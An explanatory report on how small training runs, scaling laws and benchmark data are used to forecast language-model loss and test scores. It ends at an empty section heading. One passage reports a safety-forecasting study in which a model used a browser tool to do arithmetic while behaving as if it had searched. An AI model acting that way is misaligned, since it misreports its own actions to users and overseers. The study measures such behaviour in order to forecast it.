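# How much data it takes to forecast AI models, and whether data limits AI development

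## What do the two questions about data ask?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside the program until it predicts an enormous body of writing well. Training a large model costs many millions of dollars.

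That expense gives developers a reason to forecast how good a large model will be before they pay for it, and how it will behave in public before they release it. They forecast from measurements such as the results of small training runs, test scores and samples of conversation. These measurements are forecasting data, and the first question is how many of them a good forecast requires. Training data is the text, tasks and other material from which a model learns, and the second question is whether enough of it exists for AI to keep improving.

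Forecasting data and training data can each run short without the other. In January METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, enlarged its suite of test tasks from 170 to 228, of which 31 take a skilled person eight hours or more. By May its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because METR had too few long tasks for the newest models. That shortage of forecasting data doesn't show how much text remains to train on. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) set up the reverse case in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. They trained hundreds of small models on deliberately small stocks of text, with up to 16 passes over the same material, and had plenty of measurements for fitting a formula.

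### Tokens, loss and benchmarks

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so a "7B" model has about seven billion. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make the right tokens more probable.

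Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The model's overall loss is the average across tokens, usually in text that the developers kept out of training.

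Most people care less about a model's loss than about whether it can answer chemistry questions or repair software, which they measure with a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Loss is only loosely related to benchmark scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss had sharply different abilities. Benchmark scores can also be hard to forecast because they record only successes and failures. On hard problems, a group of small models can all score about the same, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

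### The standard scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or accuracy to model size, training data or compute. The most widely used one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) and goes by the name of their model, Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and L the loss at the end of training. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set were, because language is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added when a model is too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and B/D^β is the loss added by too little training data. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. If α were 0.3, for example, making the model ten times larger would halve A/N^α, and halving it again would take another tenfold increase.

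Researchers get the five constants from experiments, not from theory. They train a set of small models, record N, D and L for each, and search for the constants that bring the formula closest to the recorded losses. They then put the N and D of a planned large model into the formula to predict its loss.

Both kinds of data therefore appear in the same equation. D is the amount of training data, and each finished run, with its N, D and L, is one data point for forecasting. Each of these data points takes a lot of training data to produce. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models to predict the performance of two large ones. The 16 runs used about 940 billion tokens in total and yielded 16 final losses for any given test.

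The formula assumes that every training token is new, so it fails when developers repeat data. It also describes only one family of models at a time, where a family shares an architecture and a mix of training text. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) fitted the formula to many published families in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* and found that all five constants often differed greatly between families.

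### Counting compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into a run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains the usual rule of thumb. To process one token, a standard model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. Hence:

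training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens takes 6 × 25 billion × 600 billion = 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 10^23. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI rules gives 10^23 FLOP as an indicative threshold above which a model that can generate language may count as general-purpose AI. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a few frontier models had used more than 10^26 FLOP, over a thousand times that threshold.

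The same 9 × 10^22 FLOP could also train a model a fifth of the size (5 billion parameters) on five times as much text (3 trillion tokens). Which of the two models has the lower loss depends on the fitted constants.

The rule has exceptions. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, note that the rule may not hold for models that handle very long texts, where compute also rises with the length of the text.

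### Five things to forecast

Researchers who forecast AI models are after quite different quantities:

- The loss of a larger training run. Choshen and colleagues gathered losses from 485 published models and predicted the largest members of each family from the smaller ones.
- The benchmark accuracy of a larger run, which is what Bhagia and colleagues predicted. Patel and colleagues also tried something less demanding. They ranked 25 candidate bodies of training text by how well a model of a billion parameters would do after training on each.
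- The missing scores of a model that already exists. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, found only 23.3% of the cells filled, and built a method to predict the rest.
- The rate at which a model will misbehave after release. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed past ChatGPT conversations with a new model writing the next reply, and counted the bad replies. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, went after failures so rare that ordinary testing may not turn up a single one.
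- Future models, along a trend. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. A forecaster plots the horizons of past models by release date and extends the line, without knowing anything about how the next model will train.

### What counts as accurate

Suppose a forecaster predicts that a model will score 80% on a benchmark, and it scores 60%. The absolute error is the difference between the two scores, 20 points, which is a problem for anyone who planned around the forecast.

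Williams and colleagues predicted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking" (using the browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search) at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000. The behaviour was 21 times as common as forecast, although the absolute error was only about 0.03 percentage points.

So for rates they use multiplicative error, which is the ratio of the predicted to the observed rate, or its inverse, whichever is larger. A perfect forecast scores 1×, and 2× means the forecast was off by a factor of two in either direction. The calculator-hacking forecast missed by 21× and the benchmark forecast by 1.33×. Because a count of zero can make the ratio infinite, they first add half a case to every count. Jones and colleagues use base-ten logarithms, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. They also report absolute error,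 the plain difference, because it shows misses on large probabilities more clearly, while the logarithm is better for small ones.

For loss, the usual measure is relative error, the difference between the forecast and the true value divided by the true value. It would work poorly for rare events, because a forecast 21 times too low has a relative error of 95%, while one 21 times too high has a relative error of 2,000%. Loss varies much less than that, and small percentage differences matter. Choshen and colleagues put the best error that scaling laws typically achieve at about 4%, which is roughly how much doubling the training tokens lowered the loss in an experiment they cite.

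A ranking can be correct even when the predicted scores are wrong. If a method puts every candidate ten points too low, the order is still right and the developer still picks the best one. The error in a trend forecast can be measured in months. If time horizons double every seven months, a forecast that is off by a factor of two is seven months early or late.

A forecast can also be accurate because it did not extrapolate far. The extrapolation factor is the compute of the predicted run divided by that of the largest run in the fit. The largest of the small models that Bhagia and colleagues trained had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 256 billion tokens, which took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP by the rule above. Their two targets took 1.6 × 10^23 and 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so the extrapolation factors are about 80 and 200. The larger extrapolation is only tenfold when measured in parameters.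 Choshen and colleagues give their "scale-up factor" in parameters, so it should not be compared directly with a ratio of compute.

### The claims

The idea that a modest amount of data is now enough to forecast AI models consists of several separate claims, each with its own forecasting data and measure of success.

| Forecast | Forecasting data | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a larger run | Five models, which can be small | "A safe bet" for a reliable fit (Choshen and colleagues) |
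| Benchmark accuracy of a larger run | 16 small runs, at 1% of the compute of the two targets | Within 2 points on four of eight benchmarks (Bhagia and colleagues) |
| Ranking of training texts | Models of 4 to 90 million parameters | As good as direct testing, for about 10,000 times less compute (Patel and colleagues) |
| Missing benchmark scores | Five scores from the model in question | Median absolute error of 3.93 points (Zeng and Papailiopoulos) |
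| Misbehaviour after release | About 1.3 million conversations, over four releases | Average multiplicative error of 1.75× (Williams and colleagues) |
| Rare misuse | 900 queries | Risk at 90,000 queries within a factor of ten, in 86% of forecasts (Jones and colleagues) |
| Future models | Time horizons of leading models since 2019 | Doubling about every seven months (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*) |

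Unlike the other rows, the last row describes a line through models that already existed, and only later models could test it.

The word "modest" also needs qualifying. Five scores are enough for Zeng and Papailiopoulos because their table already contains 2,604 scores, mostly of other models, that other people paid for. A median error of 3.93 points means that half the predictions were off by more than that. The 1% of compute in the second row was 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about a seventeenth of the compute in the 25-billion-parameter example, which is cheap for a company but too expensive for most university groups.

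Forecasting data can itself be expensive. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of fitting and checking a scaling law at industrial scale in the millions of dollars. It proposes choosing the small runs one at a time, each for how much it should narrow the prediction per unit of cost. With about 10% of the budget needed for all the small runs, this method often produced a fit close to the one from running them all.

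Many papers in the survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer did not report how many data points went into each fit. Most of the papers that reported this number used fewer than 50. The survey found no consensus on how far beyond its data, in orders of magnitude, a scaling law stays accurate.

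## How many small training runs predict the loss of a large one?

To fit a scaling law, a developer trains a set of small models of different sizes, called a ladder. They all follow one recipe, which consists of an architecture, a mix of training text and rules for how to train at each size. The developer fits a curve to the ladder's results, uses it to forecast the large model's loss, then trains the large model and compares its loss with the forecast.

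Many ladders have an "IsoFLOP" design, in which each rung is a compute budget and the developer trains several models of different sizes on every rung. At a fixed budget, a bigger model has to make do with less text, so the loss is lowest at some size between the extremes. A curve through these lowest points shows how the best achievable loss falls as compute, C, rises:

L(C) = E + K/C^γ

E is the irreducible loss, as in the Chinchilla formula, and K/C^γ is the part of the loss that more compute can remove. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) derives γ = αβ/(α + β) from the Chinchilla formula. Hoffmann and colleagues published α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 for their own models, which gives a γ of about 0.15.

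OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it fitted such a curve to smaller models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using partial results from that run. GPT-4's final loss, measured on internal OpenAI code that had been kept out of training, was very close to the prediction. But OpenAI published the forecast together with the outcome, so outsiders couldn't tell whether other forecasts had gone wrong first. The report also doesn't give the number of small runs or a figure for the error.

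### What a small error in loss is worth

Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.8 and the best small model has a loss of 2.8, an excess of 1.0. If the excess scales as compute to the power −0.05, then 1,000 times the compute multiplies it by 1,000^−0.05 = 0.708, and the forecast loss is 2.508. If the exponent is −0.055 instead, the excess falls to 0.684 and the forecast is 2.484, about 1% lower.

A 1% error matters because compute reduces the excess loss very slowly. On the curve with the exponent of 0.05, a developer needs 1,995 times the starting compute to reach a loss of 2.484, so the 1% error is equivalent to a doubling of compute. The table gives the same conversion for other errors. It assumes that the large model's loss is lower than forecast, and shows how much more compute the forecast curve would require to reach that loss.

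| Error in loss | Extra compute, exponent 0.05 | Extra compute, exponent 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.15× | 1.08× |
| 1% | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| 4% | 21× | 6.4× |

With the steeper exponent, which is closer to the Chinchilla constants, a given error in predicted loss corresponds to a smaller difference in compute. Even so, a developer can't use a forecast that misses by 4% to distinguish a new recipe that helps as much as six times the compute from one that doesn't help at all.

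The choice of formula alone can produce an error of this size. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a set of interactive charts of training runs on mathematical text, includes a fit without the irreducible term E for comparison, and states that this fit predicts too low a loss at very large compute. In the example above, a curve without E that matches the true curve's value and slope where the loss is 2.8 predicts a loss of 2.475 at 1,000 times the compute, which is 1.3% too low. Near the starting point, the two curves are almost impossible to tell apart.

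### Forecasts from published models

Choshen and colleagues used published models instead of training a ladder of their own. They collected 485 models from more than 40 families, with losses from 1.9 million training steps, and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to them. Their best typical error, 4%, is larger than the errors in the table above, but it comes from a real forecast. When they instead assumed that the largest model in a family would be no better than the best small one, they were off by 18% on average.

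Some of the forecasting error is due to chance. A random seed sets a model's starting parameters, and the same architecture trained from different seeds can end up with losses up to 3.5% apart, so one unusual model can distort the whole curve. In the Pythia family, adding the 2.8-billion-parameter model sometimes made the forecast for the largest model worse, even though it was closer to it in size than the others were. Comparing the small models with each other didn't reveal which one was causing the problem. Choshen and colleagues advise training more models of different sizes rather than repeating one size with several seeds, because this averages out the chance variation and also shows the effect of size. Their rule of five models is based on this advice.

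But those five models supply far more than five measurements, because loss can be measured at checkpoints throughout each run. Most earlier researchers used only the final loss, because developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) as training goes on, so a model halfway through a long run may differ from one that has finished a short run. Choshen and colleagues used the intermediate checkpoints anyway, and the fits improved a great deal. Checkpoints from the beginning of training were the exception, because loss is erratic then. For the OPT and Pythia families, leaving out the first 10 billion tokens cut errors from above 15% to between 4% and 10%.

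A developer can also start the large run and, once it is roughly a third complete, forecast its final loss from its losses so far. By then the developer has paid for a third of the training, so the forecast can help them abandon a bad run or plan around a good one, but it comes too late to help them decide whether to start.

The method that needs the fewest training runs is to reuse constants from earlier work. Choshen and colleagues took the two constants that describe the effect of model size from work on other models, and fitted the rest to the model family they wanted to predict. For OLMo, a family of open models, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from one-billion-parameter checkpoints with an error below 1%. For the 175-billion-parameter OPT model, the same method had an error of 15% when predicting from a 30-billion-parameter model and 37% from an 8.7-billion-parameter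 one. A developer can't know beforehand which case a new family will resemble.

### How two famous fits went wrong

Even specialists with many small training runs have fitted the wrong curve. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) recommended that a developer with ten times more compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times.

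Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the older law and found three causes for the disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues had left the network's last layer out of their compute count, which matters more in a small model because that layer is a larger share of it. The other two causes were the length of the warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate rises) and training settings that weren't tuned separately for each model size. After correcting all three, Porian and colleagues got the Chinchilla result. All three were mistakes in running small experiments or counting their compute, so more runs made the same way would have repeated them.

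*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the data points for about 240 runs from a figure in the original Chinchilla paper and fitted the formula again. The published constants didn't match the recovered points well, and the published confidence intervals were far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably made fewer than 500.

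The new fit raised the irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82. For a model with 25 billion parameters and 628 billion training tokens, the original constants give a loss of 2.01 and the new ones 2.03, a difference of about 1%. As models grow, the other two terms in the formula shrink towards zero, so the gap between the forecasts widens and approaches 0.13, the difference between the two irreducible losses.

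This replication took investigation because the original data weren't public. A survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer suggests that missing information is a common problem. Of the 51 papers it covers, 45 fitted a power law, and most left out details needed to reproduce the fit, such as how the search for the constants began, which measure of error it minimised and which runs the researchers dropped. The survey's own experiments show that such choices can change the conclusion, and it includes a checklist for reporting them.

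The intervals would be unreliable even with honest reporting. The standard method for calculating them assumes that the formula is right and that its errors at much larger scales resemble its errors on the fitted runs. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* tested this on simulated data resembling the Pythia family. At scales larger than those in the fit, intervals that should have contained the true loss 95% of the time did so only 61% of the time.

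### The Delphi ladder

The strongest public test so far comes from Marin, a project that trains language models in the open and belongs to the nonprofit Open Athena. Will Held and the Marin community described it in *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit* (2026). They forecast the loss of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP and published the forecast before the result was known. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's page for a smaller model in the same series.

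An IsoFLOP ladder includes models that are too large for their compute budget, and that smaller model is at this extreme of its rung. It has 6.7 billion parameters but trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter, which is so little text for its size that nobody would build it for use. The model at 10^23 FLOP has 25 billion parameters and, as Marin's *About Delphi* records, trained on 628 billion tokens, or about 25 per parameter.

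*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) counts 88 runs in the whole suite. Of these, 81 are small runs used for fitting, spread over seven budgets from 3.28 × 10^18 to 3.64 × 10^20 FLOP. The other seven are larger runs used to check the forecast: three at 10^21 FLOP, three at 10^22 and the one at 10^23.

Marin describes the forecast as using 300 times less compute than the large run. That figure can only refer to the biggest models in the fit, because a single run at the largest of the seven compute budgets already used about 1/275 of the large run's 10^23 FLOP. The 81 small runs together used much more. If each budget had about the same number of runs and was the same multiple of the one below, they took roughly 8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 8% of the large run. Even if every run had used the largest budget, the total would have been 29%. The six intermediate checks took another 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so Marin probably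 used several times as much compute to test the curve as to fit it.

*Meta Models* (2026) compared several ways of forecasting all seven of the larger runs. Marin's own forecast missed by 0.0182 nats on average (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), which is 0.6% to 0.9% for losses between 2 and 3. The 0.2% error at 10^23 FLOP was therefore smaller than Marin's average, but the average is still far below the 4% that Choshen and colleagues found.

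In the same comparison, a plain Chinchilla formula fitted to those 81 small runs missed the seven larger ones by 0.149 nats, about eight times Marin's error, so plenty of well-made data was not enough for an accurate forecast. The best method in *Meta Models* started from the Chinchilla fit and corrected it with a machine-learning model built for small tables. Its error averaged 0.0093 nats but rose from 0.005 at 10^21 FLOP to 0.032 at 10^23. When the researchers left out one small budget at a time and predicted it from the others, the same method missed by only 0.0044 nats. Testing within the range of the small runs therefore understated the error at 10^23 FLOP by a factor of seven.

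Eighty-one runs is also far more than five. Other recent ladders are of similar size or larger. Meta's for Llama 3 had 133 runs over ten compute budgets, and *Skaling* (2026) reports a grid of 134 configurations. Five training curves may be enough for a rough forecast in a model family whose loss scales predictably, but the public forecasts with errors below 1% used many more, where the number of runs is known.

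All of these results concern loss. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy on a benchmark is harder to predict, using the same Delphi models.

### What held the newer fits together

A curve fitted to well-trained small models predicts a lower loss than a badly trained large model will reach. The learning rate and batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates to its weights) that suit a small model are usually wrong for a large one. If the developer keeps both fixed as models grow, the curve mixes the effects of scale and bad settings, which is one of the errors Porian and colleagues found in the older law.

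Marin therefore made the settings part of the recipe. A formula sets the learning rate for each run, with lower rates for more training tokens. The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, also keeps the overall magnitude of most of the model's weight matrices at its starting value. This removes the need for weight decay, a common setting that shrinks parameters during training, so there is one less setting to get wrong at a larger scale. For the same reason, the *Skaling* grid followed a different published rule for learning rate and batch size.

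Careful tuning seems to help outside language too. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle collisions, using 136 combinations of compute budget and model size. For each combination, the researchers tried several learning rates and seeds and kept the run with the lowest loss. They then trained five larger models, whose losses differed from the forecasts by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most. Nobody has repeated the small runs with carelessly chosen settings, so we can only guess how much of the accuracy comes from tuning, though the older failures also suggest that it matters.

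Marin trained an earlier model, with 32 billion parameters, without this preparation. According to the *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), the team started the run on settings it hadn't tuned, the loss began to spike, and the team had to change the architecture partway through to finish. A curve fitted beforehand could not have allowed for this.

Some faults are too rare or too slight to show up in a few small training runs. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes several that turned up before Marin's largest run. In about one run in ten, at about one step in 10,000, a numerical error made part of the network collapse. In another test, training looked fine until Dial raised one learning rate by a factor of 1.2. The largest spikes in the gradient (the signal that tells the optimizer how to adjust the parameters) then grew from about 6 times the typical level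 to about 60 times. A developer whose settings are just below such a threshold can fit a smooth curve to small runs and see no sign of trouble.

After Delphi, Marin moved to mixture-of-experts models and kept publishing forecasts before training. It predicted a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The actual loss was lower by less than 1%. Dial reports that a second model, trained on ten times as many tokens, also came within 1% of its predicted loss, and that neither run had a loss spike.

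A 1% error in the predicted loss could still be equivalent to using 1.5 times as much compute, or even twice as much, by the conversion above. That is accurate enough for Marin's decision, since Hall estimates the new design's theoretical advantage over the Delphi recipe at a factor of 6.7. It wouldn't be accurate enough to choose between two designs that differ by 20%.

Marin's largest run is a harder test. It trained a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. This took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 25 times as much as the largest Delphi run. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the public forecast came from runs 300 times smaller. Hall wrote in September that the loss was following the predictions. Pretraining finished on 5 November.

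Open Athena called this forecast a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. The team did change the mix of training text during the run, and Dial notes, about an earlier run, that including more code lowers the training loss by itself. A higher loss than forecast would be clear evidence against the scaling law, but a lower loss could just as easily come from the changes as from an error in the curve.

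## How well do small models predict a large model's test scores?

Marin's largest Delphi model, trained with 10^23 FLOP, solves 25.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of word problems in school arithmetic. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the smaller Delphi models and found that every one trained with less than 10^22 FLOP solved between 0.5% and 2%. The scores hardly changed over a 300-fold range of compute, although the same models' loss fell steadily and predictably.

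A benchmark score can stay flat while a model improves, because most benchmarks give no partial credit. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves 0.6% of such problems. At 70% per step it solves 3%, at 80% it solves 11%, and at 90% it solves 35%. Loss is an average over every token, so it can show early progress that the score doesn't. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem, though their scores start higher. With four options, models that know nothing and models that know very little both score about 25%.

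Researchers call a sudden rise from this floor "emergence". Scores near the floor are mostly luck, which makes them a poor basis for forecasts. Suppose a forecaster tests two models, trained with 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP, on 256 problems, then draws an S-shaped curve through their scores to predict the score of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP. If the smaller model solves one problem and the larger one solves two, the forecast is 6%. If the larger one solves three instead, the forecast is 25%, and if it solves four, 51%.

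Some sudden jumps in test scores disappear when researchers switch to a smoother measure, such as the probability the model gives the right answer. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that other jumps persist. A developer who forecasts the smoother measure also has to convert that forecast into a test score.

### Forecasting in two steps

The 16-model ladder that Bhagia and colleagues built in 2024 does this conversion explicitly. Their smoother measure is task loss: the model's loss on the correct answer to each test question, divided by the length of the answer in bytes. They forecast the task loss from model size and training tokens, using the Chinchilla formula with new constants for each benchmark. Then they convert task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

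accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

L is the task loss, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, k sets how steep the curve is, and a and b set its top and bottom.

The ladder has four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Bhagia and colleagues trained each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. They fitted the loss formula to one point per run, averaged over its last five checkpoints, and the accuracy curve to about 1,400 checkpoints from all the runs. They also added an invented point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, because the small models were sometimes too weak to show where the top of the curve was.

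This ladder used 1% of the compute of the two target models, which have 7 and 13 billion parameters, and its forecasts were off by about 4 points on average over eight benchmarks. The table breaks down the errors for the 7-billion-parameter model, as percentages of the true value. The middle column gives the error in accuracy when the curve predicts it from the large model's true task loss.

| Benchmark | Error in task loss | Error in accuracy from true task loss | Error of the whole forecast |
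|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

On CommonsenseQA, the loss forecast was far off, but accuracy depended so little on loss in that range that the final forecast was still close. On ARC-Challenge, both steps erred in the same direction, so the errors added up. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points from chance alone.

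Fluctuations in a small model's task loss give a developer some warning of these failures. Bhagia and colleagues measured these fluctuations over the last ten checkpoints of their best-trained small model. Across ten benchmarks, the size of the fluctuations had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the accuracy curve for the 7-billion-parameter model. They had left two of the ten, BoolQ and Winogrande, out of the main test because they were too noisy, so the average error of 4 points comes from a slightly favourable selection of benchmarks.

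It's harder to know in advance which loss to use. Replacing task loss with ordinary loss on web text cut the prediction error for the 7-billion-parameter model from 16.9% to 1.4% on ARC-Challenge, but raised it from 1.4% to 4.5% on HellaSwag. Bhagia and colleagues could compare the two losses only because the large model already existed.

The forecasts also apply to an easier form of testing, in which the researchers computed the model's loss on each possible answer and counted the answer with the lowest loss as its choice. In the more familiar format, the prompt lists all the options and the model has to pick a letter. Models can't do this reliably until they have several billion parameters, so the ladder's smaller models provide little evidence about scores in that format.

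### Fitting scores to compute directly

At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model*, left out the intermediate loss. They fitted accuracy straight to training compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero, and C is the compute. A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula produces an S-shaped curve without any further constants. If ten times more compute halves −log Q, a score of 4% rises to 20%, and further tenfold increases raise it to 45%, 67% and 82%, so the gains grow at first and then shrink.

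Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For the main test, they used 20 training tokens per parameter, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was about 2 points, though it was 5.6 on GSM8K. In a comparison on the same models, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7.

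That seems to contradict Bhagia and colleagues, who also tried to predict accuracy in a single step and missed by more than 30 points on average. Besides using a different formula, they extrapolated much further, to about 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest small run. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated less than sevenfold, and the biggest runs in their fit could each use more compute than all of Bhagia and colleagues' small runs combined. They also dropped every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, which removes the flat part of the curve before fitting. Their method is a good choice for a developer who has already trained models that can do the task a little, but they warn that fits are brittle below a certain scale, which differs for each benchmark.

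The mix of training text also matters. In a second set of models trained only on C4, a collection of web pages, scores on general questions still followed the formula, but scores in mathematics and programming stayed at chance.

### How many benchmarks follow a smooth curve?

Lourie and colleagues checked 46 benchmarks from an earlier study. For each one, they looked at whether accuracy followed a straight line once they had transformed the loss, for example by taking its exponential. Only 18 of the 46, or 39%, did. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

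- On some benchmarks, models got worse as their loss improved.
- On some, accuracy rose and then fell, or the reverse.
- Some showed a trend buried in scatter.
- Some showed no trend at all.
- Some stayed flat and then broke upwards, so that an S-shaped curve described them better than a line.

Lourie and colleagues tested the shape of the curve and didn't predict a held-back model, so the 39% isn't the share of forecasts that came true. Their test counts benchmarks whose scores turn sharply upwards as failures, but the S-shaped curve in the two-step method can describe these if some of the small models are past the turn. Neither the line nor the S-curve works for benchmarks where accuracy falls or changes erratically.

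A bigger problem for forecasters is that the same benchmark can fall into different groups depending on which models are tested. Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of models on ten shared benchmarks and found quite different trends on three of them. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one set and followed a clean curve in the other. The teams behind the two sets had used different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set because those models covered too narrow a range of losses.

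A comparison between training datasets can reverse depending on which text researchers use to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner.

Krajewski and colleagues avoided much of this by testing popular benchmarks with one training recipe and one mix of text at a time. The two results are compatible. Scores can be quite regular within one carefully run family of models, but a developer has to check that this holds for each benchmark before relying on it.

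Lourie was also the lead author of *Small-Scale Experiments*, which reaches a more hopeful conclusion about what small models can do. It relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same text have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, whatever their size or architecture. A developer who keeps the text fixed can therefore choose between two designs by loss, without forecasting any score. But the small runs need a lot of tuning. With models of 4 to 34 million parameters, the researchers saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each scale, and no reliable one with 16. They saw a rough law with 64 and needed 256 for an accurate one. Models this small can train in under an hour on one graphics processor, so the search is affordable, but it takes far more than five runs.

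### How far ahead the forecasts hold

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured the distance at which forecasts break down. They used benchmarks on which a model has to write out a solution, GSM8K and a harder set of competition problems called MATH, with 128 problems from each. Their models were the Pythia family, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with checkpoints spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. The score was the pass rate, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. They fitted

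−log(pass rate) = E + K / C^α

with separate constants for each k, using only checkpoints below some limit of compute. Then they predicted the largest model, raised the limit and tried again.

On GSM8K, the forecasts became reliable once the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target model's compute. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the fit needed models within about a factor of 30. For one or 100 attempts, the error still levelled off at about 10% of −log(pass rate). If the true pass rate is 2%, an error of that size would put the forecast as low as 1.4% or as high as 3%.

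The fitted constants shouldn't be taken too literally. For a single attempt, E was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above 14%. The largest Delphi model already scores 25.9% on the same benchmark, though it was trained on different text.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability that a model assigns to a written reference solution. On GSM8K, the formula's constants hardly changed even when the fit used only models with 100,000 times less compute than the target. But its forecasts were only about as accurate as the others, and on MATH one of its main constants was stable over only about a 100-fold range of compute. The formula also requires the large model's probability for the reference solution, so anyone who hasn't yet trained that model must forecast this probability first.

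The factor of 100 therefore comes from one old model family on one benchmark. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI forecast further ahead for GPT-4, predicting its average log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with 1,000 times less compute. The average improved smoothly with scale, although larger models did worse than smaller ones on some problems.

### Noise in the benchmark

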